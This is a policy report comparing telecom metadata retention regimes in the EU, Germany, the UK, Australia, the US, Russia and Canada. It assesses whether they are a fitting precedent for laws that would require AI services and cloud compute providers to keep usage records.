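# Telecom metadata retention as a precedent for keeping records of AI use

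## What communications metadata and AI usage records contain

Telecom metadata retention laws make telephone and internet companies keep records of who communicated with whom, when and from where, so that police and other authorities can consult them later. The records don't include what people said or wrote. Many countries have had such laws, and courts have struck some of them down. Newer laws and proposals would have AI companies log who uses their models, or cloud companies record who rents large numbers of AI chips. Some supporters point to telecom as a precedent. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which proposes overseeing AI through the companies that supply its computing power, cites communications data retention alongside the record-keeping duties of banks and airlines.

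Whether the precedent fits depends first on what the records hold, and they differ more than the shared word "metadata" suggests.

*Content* is what a communication says, such as the words of a call, a message, a prompt or an AI answer. *Metadata* is data about a communication or the use of a service, without its content. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of telecommunications Document Pool*, a guide from a European network of digital rights groups, compares metadata to the outside of an envelope and content to the letter inside. Metadata comes in two main kinds. *Subscriber data* identify the account holder by name, address, payment details and assigned IP address (the number that marks a connection on the internet). *Traffic and location data* show who contacted whom, when, how and from where.

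The best-known legal list of these data is in the European Union's *Directive 2006/24/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), which the EU's top court annulled in 2014. It covered the source and destination of a communication, its date, time, duration and type, the equipment used, and the location of a mobile phone. It barred the retention of content, including any "information consulted using an electronic communications network". The address of a web page helps to route a request but also reveals what someone is reading, and the directive treated it as content.

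### One phone call

Suppose Anna calls Ben and both use the same mobile network. Under *Circuit Switched (CS) domain charging* (2021), a specification from the mobile network standards body 3GPP, the call produces three charging data records, which network equipment writes for billing.

1. The exchange serving Anna's phone writes a record of an outgoing call.
2. That exchange has to find Ben, so it asks the network's central subscriber database where his phone is registered. The database writes a record of the lookup.
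3. The exchange serving Ben's phone writes a record of an incoming call. If one exchange happens to serve both phones, it still writes both call records.

The number of records depends on the details of the call. If Ben is busy and his calls are forwarded to a third mobile phone, the number rises from three to six. If Anna calls a landline instead, it falls to two, the record of her outgoing call and a gateway record showing where the call left the mobile network. The two phone companies need the gateway record to settle accounts.

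3GPP's *Definition of charging information* lists the fields in Anna's record. They include the number of her SIM card, the serial number of her handset where available, the number she dialled, the exchange that wrote the record, and the cell (the area one mast antenna serves) her phone was using. The record also shows when the call began and ended, its chargeable duration, and why the connection ended. Operators can switch on another field that lists each change of cell during the call with a time stamp, so that the billing record also roughly tracks the caller's journey. Failed call attempts are also recorded. These fields apply to older, circuit-switched calls; a companion standard covers calls that travel as internet data.

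The record doesn't contain Anna's name or anything she said. Her name is in the operator's customer file, and anyone who wants to know who made the call has to match the record to that file using the SIM or telephone number.

A retention law specifies which of the network's records companies must keep. *Towards new EU data retention rules*, a briefing for the European Parliament by González Vidal and Mildebrath, reproduces a 2020 comparison of ten EU countries. In all ten, companies retained the time and duration of a call, the identifier of the person called and the location where the call started. In six, they also retained the location where it ended.

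### One request to an AI service

Suppose Anna asks an AI service to compare train fares, and the model searches the web before it answers. OpenAI's documents describe most of the steps in handling such a request, though the details depend on whether she types into ChatGPT or uses a program that sends requests through OpenAI's API, its interface for software.

OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), which covers ChatGPT, lists the subscriber data tied to an account: name, contact details, date of birth, payment information and transaction history. When a user connects, the service logs the IP address, browser, device identifiers, time of the request and features used. It also estimates the user's general area from the IP address. An API customer has no browser session to log. Its program instead identifies the account with a key, which is a long password. OpenAI offers API customers an audit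 log with about fifty types of event, such as the creation or deletion of a key.

The model then reads the prompt and writes a reply, both of which are content. Some API features store the exchange so that a later request can use it, and OpenAI calls this stored data application state. One of its main interfaces keeps the data for 30 days by default, and its interface for agents keeps it until the customer deletes it.

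The web search also leaves a record, because OpenAI counts web search calls separately from the text the model handles. OpenAI warns that if the model instead calls a tool that another company runs, that company's retention policy applies to whatever the model sends there. So a firm Anna has never heard of may hold part of the record of her request.

Billing data are the AI usage records most similar to telephone records. OpenAI's API usage data give the number of requests and the number of input and output tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), which customers can group by API key. Nobody could tell from these figures what a user asked about.

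AI usage records can include the results of safety checks. By default, OpenAI writes abuse-monitoring logs for nearly all API use and keeps them for up to 30 days. These logs may contain prompts, replies and the outputs of classifiers, which are smaller models that sort text into categories. Microsoft says that classifiers on its version of the service look for set categories of harm in prompts and replies and rate the severity of each. It says a second system looks for patterns of abuse in each customer's use over time.

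An *AI usage record* here means the data that describe a use of an AI system: account, time, IP address, model, amount of text processed, tools called and any safety flags. OpenAI keeps these data in several logs with different deletion dates, so a law that covered "the usage record" would have to specify which logs it meant.

### One rental of AI chips

A customer who wants to train or run their own model can rent the hardware from a cloud company. The specialised chips sit in computers called nodes, and linked nodes form a cluster. Heim and colleagues sorted what cloud companies know about such a customer into five layers, drawing on interviews and the privacy policies of large and small providers in 2024.

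| Layer | Examples | Do cloud companies collect it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses, times of access | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Hardware requested, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster | Electricity drawn, data traffic between nodes | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Node | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
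| Workload | Code, training data, settings | No; the systems typically prevent it | Does not arise |

A *compute record* shows how much hardware a customer used, for how long and in what configuration. It is coarse, but the billing data alone sets an upper limit on how much computation the customer can have done, which is the number of chips multiplied by the seconds of use and the top speed of each chip. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, rented for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds), can perform at most 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The true figure will be lower, because chips spend time waiting for data. The limit also covers only one provider, and a customer can split the work among several.

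### Four duties

People who argue about "logging" often have different obligations in mind. A law can make a company create a record, keep it, disclose it on request, or report it unprompted, and it can impose any of these without the others.

The European Union's data retention directive applied only to data that companies already generated or processed in supplying their services, so it did not require them to collect anything new. By contrast, the identity checks that the US Department of Commerce proposed for foreign cloud customers in early 2024 would require new records from providers that had asked only for a card number and an email address.

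The directive mainly required companies to keep data for at least six months and at most two years. Without a mandate, a company can decide to keep nothing. For example, OpenAI sells approved business customers an arrangement called zero data retention, under which it processes prompts and replies but does not store them afterwards.

The directive required countries to let authorities have the data in specific cases, and required companies to store the data so that they could answer requests without undue delay. It imposed no duty to report on individuals, and the yearly statistics that governments had to send to the European Commission could not contain personal data.

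AI companies in the United States must already report apparent child sexual abuse material. OpenAI keeps images flagged as such for manual review even when the customer has zero data retention, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Heim and colleagues think it will often be enough for cloud companies to keep records internally and hand them over under existing legal powers, such as a warrant, but that regulators may want unprompted reports of large training runs.

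Content can also be kept without the AI provider's staff seeing it. The same OpenAI document describes a system in which the content stays on the customer's own infrastructure, automated checks for misuse run across related requests, and OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert.

### Traffic analysis

Traffic analysis means drawing conclusions from the pattern of communications without reading them. A few weeks of call records show which cell a phone is in at night, and so roughly where its owner lives, as well as which numbers the owner calls most. EDRi holds that such data can be as sensitive as content, and researchers have tested this claim by experiment. The method also works on computers. Heim and colleagues expected that a cloud company could recognise a frontier training run in 2024 without seeing any code, because of its tens of thousands of chips, their fairly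 constant activity, the regular pattern of messages between nodes and the lack of traffic with the outside internet. AI requests can be analysed by their timing and length. Thousands of long prompts with one-word answers, arriving at even intervals, probably come from a program sorting documents.

### How far the two cases match

Telecom metadata and AI usage records are alike mostly in how they are created. Telecom operators and AI companies both create them to run the service and bill customers, so most of the data exist before any law requires them, and a mandate mainly changes when the company may delete them. Both kinds of record point to an account or a device, and linking that account or device to a person takes a further step, which can go wrong. For example, a family may share a phone, or an app built on another company's model may send all its users' requests under one key.

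Records of both kinds are also spread across different systems. When a subscriber takes a call abroad, the home network and the visited network each record it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that when a business uses Anthropic's models through Bedrock, a service in Amazon's cloud, the retained data stay in that cloud. When the business uses Anthropic's own platform on the same cloud, Anthropic handles the data.

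The largest difference is that an AI service is a party to the conversation. A phone company carries speech without needing to understand it, so its charging records never contained any, and operators could easily comply with the directive's ban on retaining content. An AI model has to process every word to answer, so its maker holds the content at least briefly, and often for weeks in the logs it uses to catch abuse. A rule for AI that copied the ban would either exclude those logs or force companies to separate the content from the rest.

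AI metadata have no equivalent of the most revealing field in a call record, the number dialled. That number shows who knows whom, whereas every AI request goes to the same recipient. AI metadata can help tie a known incident to an account, but they give little help in noticing that something is wrong, which creates pressure to keep prompts and replies as well. In June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30 days' retention of both for its most capable models, even for business customers for whom it had previously kept nothing. It said that some attacks can be seen only across many requests, as when somebody sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. Anthropic later said that it would let eligible customers hold the data on servers of their choosing instead.

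AI usage records can also include labels that classifiers assign to chats. These labels don't quote the chat, and OpenAI describes such outputs as metadata derived from customer content. But a label that marks a chat as being about self-harm reveals its subject, as if a phone company had noted on the bill what a call was about. Such a label doesn't fit neatly into either content or metadata. Labels can also be kept longer than the chats they describe. When Anthropic's systems flag a chat as breaking the rules, the company keeps the chat for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven, so the scores can remain for years after the text needed to check them is gone.

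The last difference is automation. A user can set an AI agent, a model that plans and carries out a task in many steps, to work for hours, or can run dozens of them at once. One instruction may then produce hundreds of requests and tool calls, and the time of a request doesn't show that the user was active then. OpenAI can mark usage that comes through its own agent service, but other traffic may carry only the label "unlabeled", whether a person or a program sent it. Automatic diallers caused a mild form of this problem in telecom. Agents also raise the question of whether the software did what its user asked, which never arose with call records. To answer it, an investigator needs the sequence of tool calls and the user's original instruction, which is content rather than metadata.

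## How countries require telecom companies to keep metadata

Without a legal duty to keep metadata, phone and internet companies often delete it quickly. German internet providers keep records of which customer had which IP address for a few days or not at all, according to an estimate in the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026). This federal government bill would require them to keep the records for three months.

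A retention mandate has to specify which companies it covers, which fields they keep and for how long, who pays, and who can use the records. Countries have made these choices very differently.

| Regime | Who keeps records | Which fields | For how long | Who pays | Who may ask | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive, 2006 | Providers of public phone and internet services | Source, destination, time, duration, type, equipment, mobile location | 6 months to 2 years, at each country's choice | Each country decided | Authorities named in national law | Void since 2014 |
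| Germany, 2026 bill | Internet access providers | IP address, port numbers where needed, line and user identifiers, start and end times | 3 months | Providers, with a state fee per request | Police, other security authorities and intelligence agencies | Before parliament |
| UK, 2016 Act | Companies that receive a notice | Whatever metadata the notice lists, including internet connection records | Up to 12 months | Companies, with a government contribution | Police, intelligence agencies and other listed bodies | In force, with changes in 2018 and 2024 |
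| Australia, 2015 Act | Phone companies and internet providers | Subscriber, source, destination, time, type, location | 2 years; subscriber data until 2 years after the account closes | Companies, with government grants for set-up | About 20 law enforcement agencies and the security service ASIO | In force |
| United States | Carriers that bill toll calls | Caller's name, address and number; number called; date, time and length | 18 months | Carriers | Investigators with a subpoena, court order or warrant, depending on the data | Toll rule in force; no general mandate |
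| Russia, 2016 laws | Phone and internet operators; online messaging services | Metadata and content | Operators: 3 years for metadata, up to 6 months for content | Companies | Security service and police | In force |

### The EU directive and the laws that outlived it

The 2006 directive specified which data companies had to keep and left most other choices to national governments. Each country chose a retention period within the directive's limits, defined serious crime, set a procedure for access and decided whether to reimburse companies. In April 2014 the EU's Court of Justice declared the directive invalid because it covered everyone's data without distinction. The national laws that implemented it didn't automatically become invalid. National courts struck down some of them, governments rewrote others, and a few stayed in force largely unchanged.

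*Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (Mildebrath and González Vidal) compares the current rules in ten EU countries. Poland, Estonia and Spain require companies to keep metadata for 12 months, though Spain's government can change the period to anything between six months and two years. France requires one to five years, depending on the type of data. In Ireland, companies keep telephone and internet metadata only when the High Court orders it on national security grounds, for at most a year. Portugal requires companies to keep basic identity data and IP addresses for a year, but a judge must authorise any retention of traffic and location data in advance.

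Italy has the longest retention period of the ten countries, at six years, but only for investigations of organised crime and terrorism. Otherwise, the periods are 24 months for telephone data, 12 months for internet traffic data and 30 days for records of unanswered calls. Phone companies cannot tell in advance which calls will matter to a terrorism case, so in effect they have to keep records of all calls for six years. An AI law with a longer period for, say, attempts to build biological weapons would have the same problem. AI companies could avoid it somewhat, because their classifiers flag some requests as they arrive. The longer period could apply only to flagged records, though it would not cover requests the classifiers missed.

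In mid-2026, four EU countries (Austria, the Netherlands, Romania and Slovenia) had no general mandate to retain metadata for criminal investigations, according to González Vidal and Mildebrath. Investigators there rely on records that companies keep for business reasons and on preservation orders, which stop a company from deleting particular existing records. Slovenia allows these orders to last 30 days, extendable once to 60, while Austria allows 12 months.

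Several governments have tried to keep retention broad while staying within the limits set by the EU court. Courts struck down two Belgian retention laws, and in 2022 Belgium passed a third, which requires retention in geographical areas that meet set criteria. The Belgian Constitutional Court upheld most of this law in 2024. Berthélémy and Lund (2026), who both work for digital rights groups that oppose mandatory retention, object in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission's mass data retention* that the areas add up to almost the whole country. France and Denmark justify general retention by citing a threat to national security. The EU court allows general retention while such a threat lasts, but Berthélémy and Lund describe the French and Danish measures as permanent in practice.

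Telecom companies complain about the cost of following many different national rules. Such differences would probably cause AI companies more trouble, because a phone network sits mostly in one country, while an AI company often serves customers in dozens of countries from the same systems. The AI company would have to either sort its logs by each user's country, which it may know only from an IP address, or apply one country's rule to everybody.

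### Germany's plan for IP addresses

Germany has had no mandatory retention in force since 2010 because of constitutional challenges. The current bill is much narrower than the 2006 directive. It would create a dataset recording only which customer had a given IP address at a given second.

Suppose a fraudulent online shop goes live at 14:03:27, and the hosting company's log shows the IP address of whoever set it up. The police give the address and time to the internet provider that owns the address, and the provider looks up the customer. The address alone is often not enough, because providers share one public address among many customers and tell them apart by port numbers, which mark individual connections. The German federal government would therefore require providers to keep port numbers too, where they need them to identify the customer. Providers would also keep an identifier for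 the line, a user identifier, and the start and end of each IP address assignment to the second, with the time zone.

The new duty would not allow providers to keep content or any data about which online services a customer used. Providers would have to store the records separately from all other customer data and delete them irreversibly after three months. The national network regulator would check compliance, and the government expects it to need 26 more specialist staff. Providers would pay for storage and receive 15 euros for each answer covering up to three addresses.

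The bill is less strict about access. Police need an initial suspicion of an offence, but the offence doesn't have to be serious and no judge has to approve the request. The Piratenpartei's *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (2026), a press release from a small party that campaigns against the bill, points out that intelligence agencies could also obtain the data. It also criticises the government for refusing both a separate evaluation of the scheme and an expiry date.

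The bill also introduces preservation orders. A prosecutor could order a telecom company to preserve traffic data for up to three months, even if investigators have not yet met the conditions for seeing it, and a court could extend the order by up to three more. The order would have to concern people with a personal or geographical link to the suspected offence. Investigators would normally need a court's approval to read the data. Companies would get 25 euros for each phone number or other identifier, and 190 euros for preserving the data of a whole area.

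The government sent the bill to parliament on 19 June 2026, and it was still pending in mid-November. The Bundesrat (2026), the chamber that represents the German states, welcomed it. In July the Bundesregierung (2026) refused to let the states' domestic intelligence agencies issue preservation orders, and noted that the bill doesn't give federal intelligence agencies that power either. The detectives' association BDK (2025) had backed an earlier draft, arguing that an IP address is the only lead in many investigations.

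At a parliamentary hearing in October, Niko Härting of the German Bar Association said that the three-month period was arbitrary. Figures from the federal criminal police, which the Piratenpartei quotes, partly support him. The police examined about 66,000 suspected cases involving images of child abuse and calculated that they could have traced about 85% of them to a connection with 14 days of retention, and about 90% with 26 days. The remaining two months could therefore help with at most another 10% of such cases. The police and the government caution that the figures don't apply directly to other crimes, some of which come to light much later.

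The German plan matters for AI usage records because an IP address in an AI company's log identifies nobody until an internet provider matches it to a customer. If German providers delete the records needed for that match after a few days, an AI company that keeps IP addresses for a year would do little to help identify users who gave a false name and paid nothing. A card payment or a verified phone number would identify the user without the provider's help. The bill would also let investigators obtain usage data from "digital services", a category that probably includes chatbots, but it would not require those services to store anything.

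### Notices in the United Kingdom

Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a telecom company has to keep metadata only if a minister sends it a notice. The notice lists the data the company must keep and for how long, up to 12 months. The minister must consider the notice necessary and proportionate for a purpose in the Act, such as national security or fighting serious crime, and a Judicial Commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must approve it. The company can ask for a review, but it generally may not reveal that it has received a notice, so its customers can't find out whether one covers their records.

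A British notice can require a company to generate data it would not otherwise have. This matters most for internet connection records, which show which online services a device connected to and when, but not which pages the user read. The EU directive, the Australian scheme and the German bill all exclude these records. An internet connection record could show that a phone contacted an AI service at 23:10, so British telecom law can already produce a limited record of AI use without involving the AI company.

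Parliament has significantly changed the regime twice. Regulations in 2018 restricted police access to records of who contacted whom, when and where, allowing it only for serious crime, which here includes any offence that can carry a year in prison. They also moved approval of most requests from the police to an independent office under the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the judge who oversees the Act.

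The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 mostly widened the government's powers. The intelligence agencies and the National Crime Agency can now search internet connection records for unknown people who used a specified service in a specified period. Previously they had to start from a known person or a known time of use. The Act also made retention notices enforceable against companies abroad. A company that contests a notice must not change its systems during the review in ways that would reduce the authorities' existing access.

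A few companies handle a large share of AI use, so a government could cover most of it with a handful of notices and spare small firms the expense. But the notices would be secret, so outsiders couldn't judge them as they can a statute that lists the fields for every company.

### One list for the whole industry in Australia

Australia, by contrast, wrote a single list for the whole industry. Its 2015 data retention law, an amendment to the Telecommunications (Interception and Access) Act, sets out six categories of data: details of the subscriber and account; the source of a communication; its destination; its date, time and duration; its type; and the location of the equipment. Every phone company and internet provider within the scheme must keep this data for two years, except for most subscriber data, which it must keep until two years after the customer closes the account.

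Australian law requires telecom companies to create any listed item that their networks don't already produce. The EU directive did not require this. An AI law based on the directive would give investigators whatever each company already logs. Under the Australian model, they would get the same fields from every company, but some companies would have to start collecting data about their users.

Companies must encrypt the retained data. The law does not require them to keep content or the internet addresses their customers visit. It covers only carriers and internet providers with infrastructure in Australia, so foreign messaging apps largely fall outside it. The government gave the industry about 128 million Australian dollars in grants to help pay for setting up the scheme, and agencies that request data pay the cost of answering.

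About 20 law enforcement agencies and ASIO, the domestic security service, can obtain the data. In most cases a senior officer of the agency approves the request without a warrant, but an agency that wants a journalist's records in order to identify a source needs one.

### Preservation requests in the United States

The United States has never had a general requirement for telecom companies to keep metadata. The closest is a Federal Communications Commission rule on toll calls, which are calls with a separate charge, traditionally long-distance ones. For 18 months, carriers must keep the caller's name, address and number, the number called, and the date, time and length of the call. Flat-rate plans have removed the separate charge from most American calls, so the rule probably covers a much smaller share of calls than it did in the 1980s.

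For everything else, investigators depend on what companies choose to keep. Under the Stored Communications Act, they can ask a provider, without going to a judge, to preserve the records it already holds. The provider must then keep them for 90 days, and for another 90 if investigators renew the request. To see the records, investigators need a subpoena for basic subscriber and call data, a court order for most other metadata, and generally a warrant for a week or more of past phone location data. The National Security Agency's bulk collection of phone records, which Congress ended in 2015, also drew on records that carriers held for their own purposes.

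A preservation request doesn't oblige the company to save records it creates later, and it can't bring back deleted data, so it works well only if investigators learn of a crime before the company deletes the records. The Act also covers "remote computing services", a term broad enough to include many cloud companies. If an AI company keeps its logs for 30 days, a preservation request on day 20 would save them, but one on day 40 would usually be too late.

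### Content and metadata in Russia

Russia's 2016 laws, named after the member of parliament Irina Yarovaya, go much further than any of the others. Phone and internet operators must keep metadata for three years and content, including call recordings and message text, for up to six months. Messaging services and other online platforms on a government register have similar duties, and must give the Federal Security Service (FSB) the means to decrypt messages they encode.

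Russian telecom companies pay for the storage. Because content takes up far more space than call records, the government phased in the duty to store internet traffic, starting in 2018 with 30 days' worth. Operators must install equipment that connects the FSB, Russia's security service, directly to their networks, so it doesn't need them to answer requests. Russian law requires a court order to intercept content, but the FSB doesn't have to show the order to the operator, so the operator has no opportunity to refuse.

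Recording every call is a large new task for a phone company, but an AI company already holds its users' prompts. A government could therefore get a Russian-style archive of AI conversations just by forbidding AI companies to delete them.

### The European Commission's plan for a new law

The European Commission (2025) announced in June 2025 that it would assess the case for new EU retention rules. It argued that 85% of criminal investigations now rely on electronic evidence. It planned to finish the assessment in early 2026 and suggested that a proposal could follow by the end of June, but it had published neither the assessment nor a proposal by July. González Vidal and Mildebrath reported that the prospects had become more uncertain because at least one influential member state had reservations. Berthélémy and Lund, writing on 20 November, still referred to the Commission's plans.

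Most EU governments want an EU law on data retention. The Council of the EU's *Future rules on data retention in the European Union* (2025), a summary of their positions that Denmark wrote while chairing the Council's meetings, records support for a retention period of about one year, and never less than six months. Some governments want the EU period to be a minimum that they could exceed. Most want companies to keep, at a minimum, data that identify the user, and also traffic and location data, but not the content of communications. They also want the law to exclude national security entirely, which would give countries such as France more room to continue their current practices.

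Support varies among EU countries. France and Slovakia have complained that the EU court gives privacy too much weight. Germany has traditionally insisted on full compliance with the court's rulings. The Netherlands, which has no mandate of its own, now wants an EU law to end its legal uncertainty.

The widest expansion would be in which companies have to keep metadata. About 97% of mobile messages now travel through apps such as WhatsApp and Signal rather than as text messages, and some governments want those apps to keep metadata too. Governments also suggested including cloud storage and hosting companies, VPN providers, gaming platforms, food delivery services and car makers. Their list doesn't include AI services, but most governments want rules that can cover more services as technology and the market change, so AI services could be added later.

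EDRi objects that some services can't comply with retention rules without weakening their own protections. Signal, for example, uses a technique that hides the sender of a message from the company, and EDRi compares a duty to record the sender to a backdoor. AI companies that offer zero data retention would face a milder problem, because they can see the data they don't store. They could comply, but they would have to stop offering zero retention.

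The main dispute is whether preservation orders could replace a mandate. EDRi argues that police already have access to ample data, and that the EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which took effect in August 2026, makes it easier to obtain. Under that regulation, an authority in one EU country can order a company in another to preserve or hand over data. Europol and Eurojust, the EU agencies for police and judicial cooperation, reply that companies routinely delete traffic data before a request arrives. Governments add that companies may never store the data, because unlimited calls and prepaid plans don't need itemised bills. This gap in records would probably be smaller for AI services that charge by the token, since they have to meter each customer's use.

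Telecom companies want a single set of rules, compensation for their costs and some freedom over the technical details. Microsoft would limit any retention duty to subscriber and traffic data that companies already hold, and suggests possible exemptions for small firms and for those that sell only to other businesses. An exemption for business suppliers would leave a large gap in records of AI use, because many people use a model through another company's app.

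The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, supports common rules if they strictly follow the court's case law. It has warned against imposing a retention duty on everyone who handles data. A 2024 judgment allowed the general retention of IP addresses under strict conditions, and the board warned against using it to justify keeping more revealing data.

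Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the EU court, later proposed something close to that extension in his opinion of 3 September 2026 on the Belgian law. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026) summarises the opinion. Szpunar would let countries require general retention of traffic and location data if companies store the different categories in watertight separation, so that nobody can combine them into a picture of a person's life. Retention would also have to be limited to what is strictly necessary. In his view, the Belgian law fails this test, partly because it lets companies decide which data they need and extend the retention period.

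Berthélémy and Lund urge the court to reject the proposal, which they see as permitting the mass retention that the court has ruled out since 2014. An Advocate General's opinion doesn't bind the judges. If they follow it, the Commission could propose a mandate nearly as broad as the 2006 directive, with much stricter storage rules. If they don't, the Commission will have to draft a narrower mandate or find criteria for targeted retention that governments accept. Most governments have already told the Council that such criteria would be too hard to apply and too easy for criminals to evade.

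## Which laws and proposals would require records of AI use

Few laws require companies to keep records of who uses AI. Most of those that do, or might, are general laws on policing, cybersecurity or product safety that are worded broadly enough to cover AI services.

| Rule | Who keeps records | What they keep | For how long | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Bill C-22 | "Core providers", and any electronic service that receives a ministerial order | Categories of metadata still to be listed | At most 6 months | Both houses have passed it, in different versions |
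| EU AI Act | Makers and professional users of high-risk AI systems | Automatic logs of how the system ran | At least 6 months | Duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| China, several rules | Network operators, including AI services | Network logs and users' verified identities | At least 6 months for logs | In force |
| India, 2022 directions | Companies in general; extra duties for cloud, VPN and data centre companies | System logs; customers' identity, IP addresses and purpose | 180 days for logs; 5 years after a customer leaves for the rest | In force |

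### Canada's Bill C-22

Canada has never required telecom companies to keep metadata on all their customers. Bill C-22, the Lawful Access Act, would let the government require this. The government introduced the bill in March 2026, and the House of Commons passed it on 18 June. The Senate passed it on 3 December by 58 votes to 6, as Geist (2026) reports in *I Obviously Believe It Can*, but with amendments, so it has gone back to the House. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, asked senators to change the bill. In his blog posts, he covers the Senate stage in detail and argues against parts of the bill.

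The bill applies to "electronic service providers". As first introduced, *Bill C-22* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) defines an electronic service as one that involves creating, storing, processing or transmitting information by electronic means. A provider is anyone who offers such a service to people in Canada or does business there. ChatGPT and a bank's website both easily fit this definition. According to Geist's *Surveillance By Design* (2026), officials told senators in November that the wording is broader than in any comparable country they had examined and that it can cover AI services.

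A company that meets the definition doesn't yet have to keep anything. The duty can arise in two ways.

The federal cabinet can put a class of companies on a list of core providers and then write regulations for them. The list was empty when the government introduced the bill. The government expects it to include traditional telecom companies and satellite providers (Government of Canada, *Backgrounder*, 2026), and Public Safety Minister Gary Anandasangaree has since also mentioned social media companies. When a senator asked about VPN providers, Anandasangaree said expanding to other platforms was "not what is immediately envisioned", but that the government wanted to be able to do so as technology develops. Like VPN providers, AI companies are probably not in the government's immediate plans but could be added later.

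The minister can also issue an order to a single company, whether or not it is on the list, and the order can contain anything that a regulation for core providers could. The company can respond before the minister makes the order, and the Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, must find the minister's conclusions reasonable. The company must then comply, and may not reveal the order without permission. A company that disobeys faces a fine of up to 500,000 Canadian dollars for each day of the offence. Like a British retention notice, such an order could require an AI company to keep records without its users knowing. The minister's annual report would give the number of orders and the classes of company that received them, though the minister could black out parts of it.

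In June the House narrowed both powers. The House of Commons of Canada's *SECU Committee Report* (2026) lists the changes. The maximum retention period fell from one year to six months. An order can last at most two years, and the minister can no longer extend it without fresh approval from the commissioner. Cabinet may require retention of a category of metadata only if it is satisfied that the category "and all its elements" are essential for effective and timely investigations. The committee didn't add the same test for ministerial orders.

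The bill doesn't list the metadata that companies would have to keep. Officials told the House committee that they would set the list in regulations after the bill became law, in consultation with police, security agencies and the telecom industry. They could later change the regulations without new legislation. According to Global News, Shannon Hiegel, a senior Public Safety official, argued that technical terms written into the law could soon become obsolete and make it useless. That is a fair point about technology, but leaving the list to regulations means that Parliament is voting on a retention power without knowing which records it will cover. The Australian parliament, by contrast, wrote its six categories into the statute.

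### Whether prompts, topic labels and token counts are excluded

Regulations under the bill can't make core providers retain information that would reveal a person's web browsing history, their social media activities or the content of their transmissions. The bill defines content as "the substance, meaning or purpose" of the information. The phrase comes from Canada's Criminal Code, where it separates the message in a phone call or email from its routing data. Nobody has yet applied the phrase to an AI service, so the answers below are interpretations of the text.

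If Anna asks a chatbot how to contest her dismissal from work, her prompt and the reply are content, so a regulation could not require the chatbot's provider to keep either.

The company's classifier then labels the chat "employment law". The exclusion depends on what a record would reveal, whatever its form, so this label should count as excluded content. So should a label such as "fraud", which might also reveal the purpose of a chat. A flag showing only that some automated check fired is harder to classify. It shows that the chat may have broken a rule but not which one, and the government could plausibly argue that this doesn't reveal the chat's meaning.

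No one could learn anything about Anna's job from a token count, so the count is almost certainly not content. A regulation could require the company to keep it with her account number, her IP address and the time. Whether the counts are content is less certain if the company keeps one for every request, because the pattern over many requests can show what a program is doing. A monthly total would avoid this problem and still show heavy use.

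Other fields in an AI usage record could reveal content less obviously. A general model name is harmless, but if Anna used a chatbot called "Divorce Adviser", the name reveals the subject. If an AI agent opens web pages for her, a list of their addresses looks much like her browsing history, although she never visited the pages herself. A regulation that simply required "model" and "tools called" could therefore include excluded information, so its drafters would need to limit those fields to general names such as "web search".

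The exclusions limit only the power to require retention, a gap that matters more for AI than for telephones. Under a separate power, the government can require companies to be able to extract information that police or the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) are legally authorized to obtain, which can include content. The government could not make an AI company that stores no prompts archive all users' prompts, but it could probably require the company to be able to capture the prompts of one user named in a warrant.

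### Records that a company doesn't already keep

The sharpest argument in the Senate was about whether companies would have to keep data they don't now collect. Senator Colin Deacon proposed a one-sentence amendment to rule this out. Public Safety officials opposed it, saying it "would undermine one of the key goals of the legislation". Their example, described in *The Bill C-22 Surveillance Map* (Geist, 2026), was the signals that phones exchange with cell towers. Phone companies don't always keep these signals, which police could use to work out later where a phone had been. An official added that some metadata is "available in the system somewhere" even if the company has no business use for it, and that under Deacon's amendment companies could stop collecting data to avoid retaining it.

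The committee rejected the amendment by 8 votes to 5. The next day a 6–6 tie kept it from reopening the question, and the full Senate rejected the limit by 38 votes to 32.

This would greatly affect an AI company that offers zero data retention, because its servers must still handle an IP address, an account key and a token count for each request. By the officials' reasoning, a regulation could require the company to keep that metadata because it is already in the system. Assistant Commissioner Richard Burchill of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) told senators that metadata passes through every electronic service provider's systems, and that it "becomes problematic" if a provider replies that collecting it doesn't fit its business model. Geist (2026), in *Doubling Down on Metadata*, concludes that such companies would have to collect the data or leave Canada. An AI company could also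 withdraw only its zero-retention product, which would be a smaller loss to the country but would still hurt the hospitals and law firms that buy it.

### The arguments for and against the bill

The government's main argument is that police and CSIS can already get legal authority for data, but often find that the company can't supply it. In a debate published by openparliament.ca, one supporter told the House that investigations had stalled because providers had never built systems to respond to a court order. The government also presents the bill as restrained, since it would place duties on selected providers and spare whole sectors, including small firms.

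Police emphasise how long they wait for data. Ottawa's police chief, Eric Stubbs, said that investigators in one case waited between 12 days and 11 weeks for data on six social media accounts allegedly used to spread sexualised AI deepfakes, according to The Deep Dive's *Why Bill C-22 Still Gives Police Warrantless Reach*. This is good evidence for faster procedures but weaker evidence for requiring retention, because the companies evidently still had data to send. A retention mandate would help in such a case only if some records expired while the police were waiting.

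Senator Baltej Dhillon, who sponsored the bill in the Senate, called retention "the essential part of this bill". Geist points out that the government's first lawful access bill, C-2, didn't include retention.

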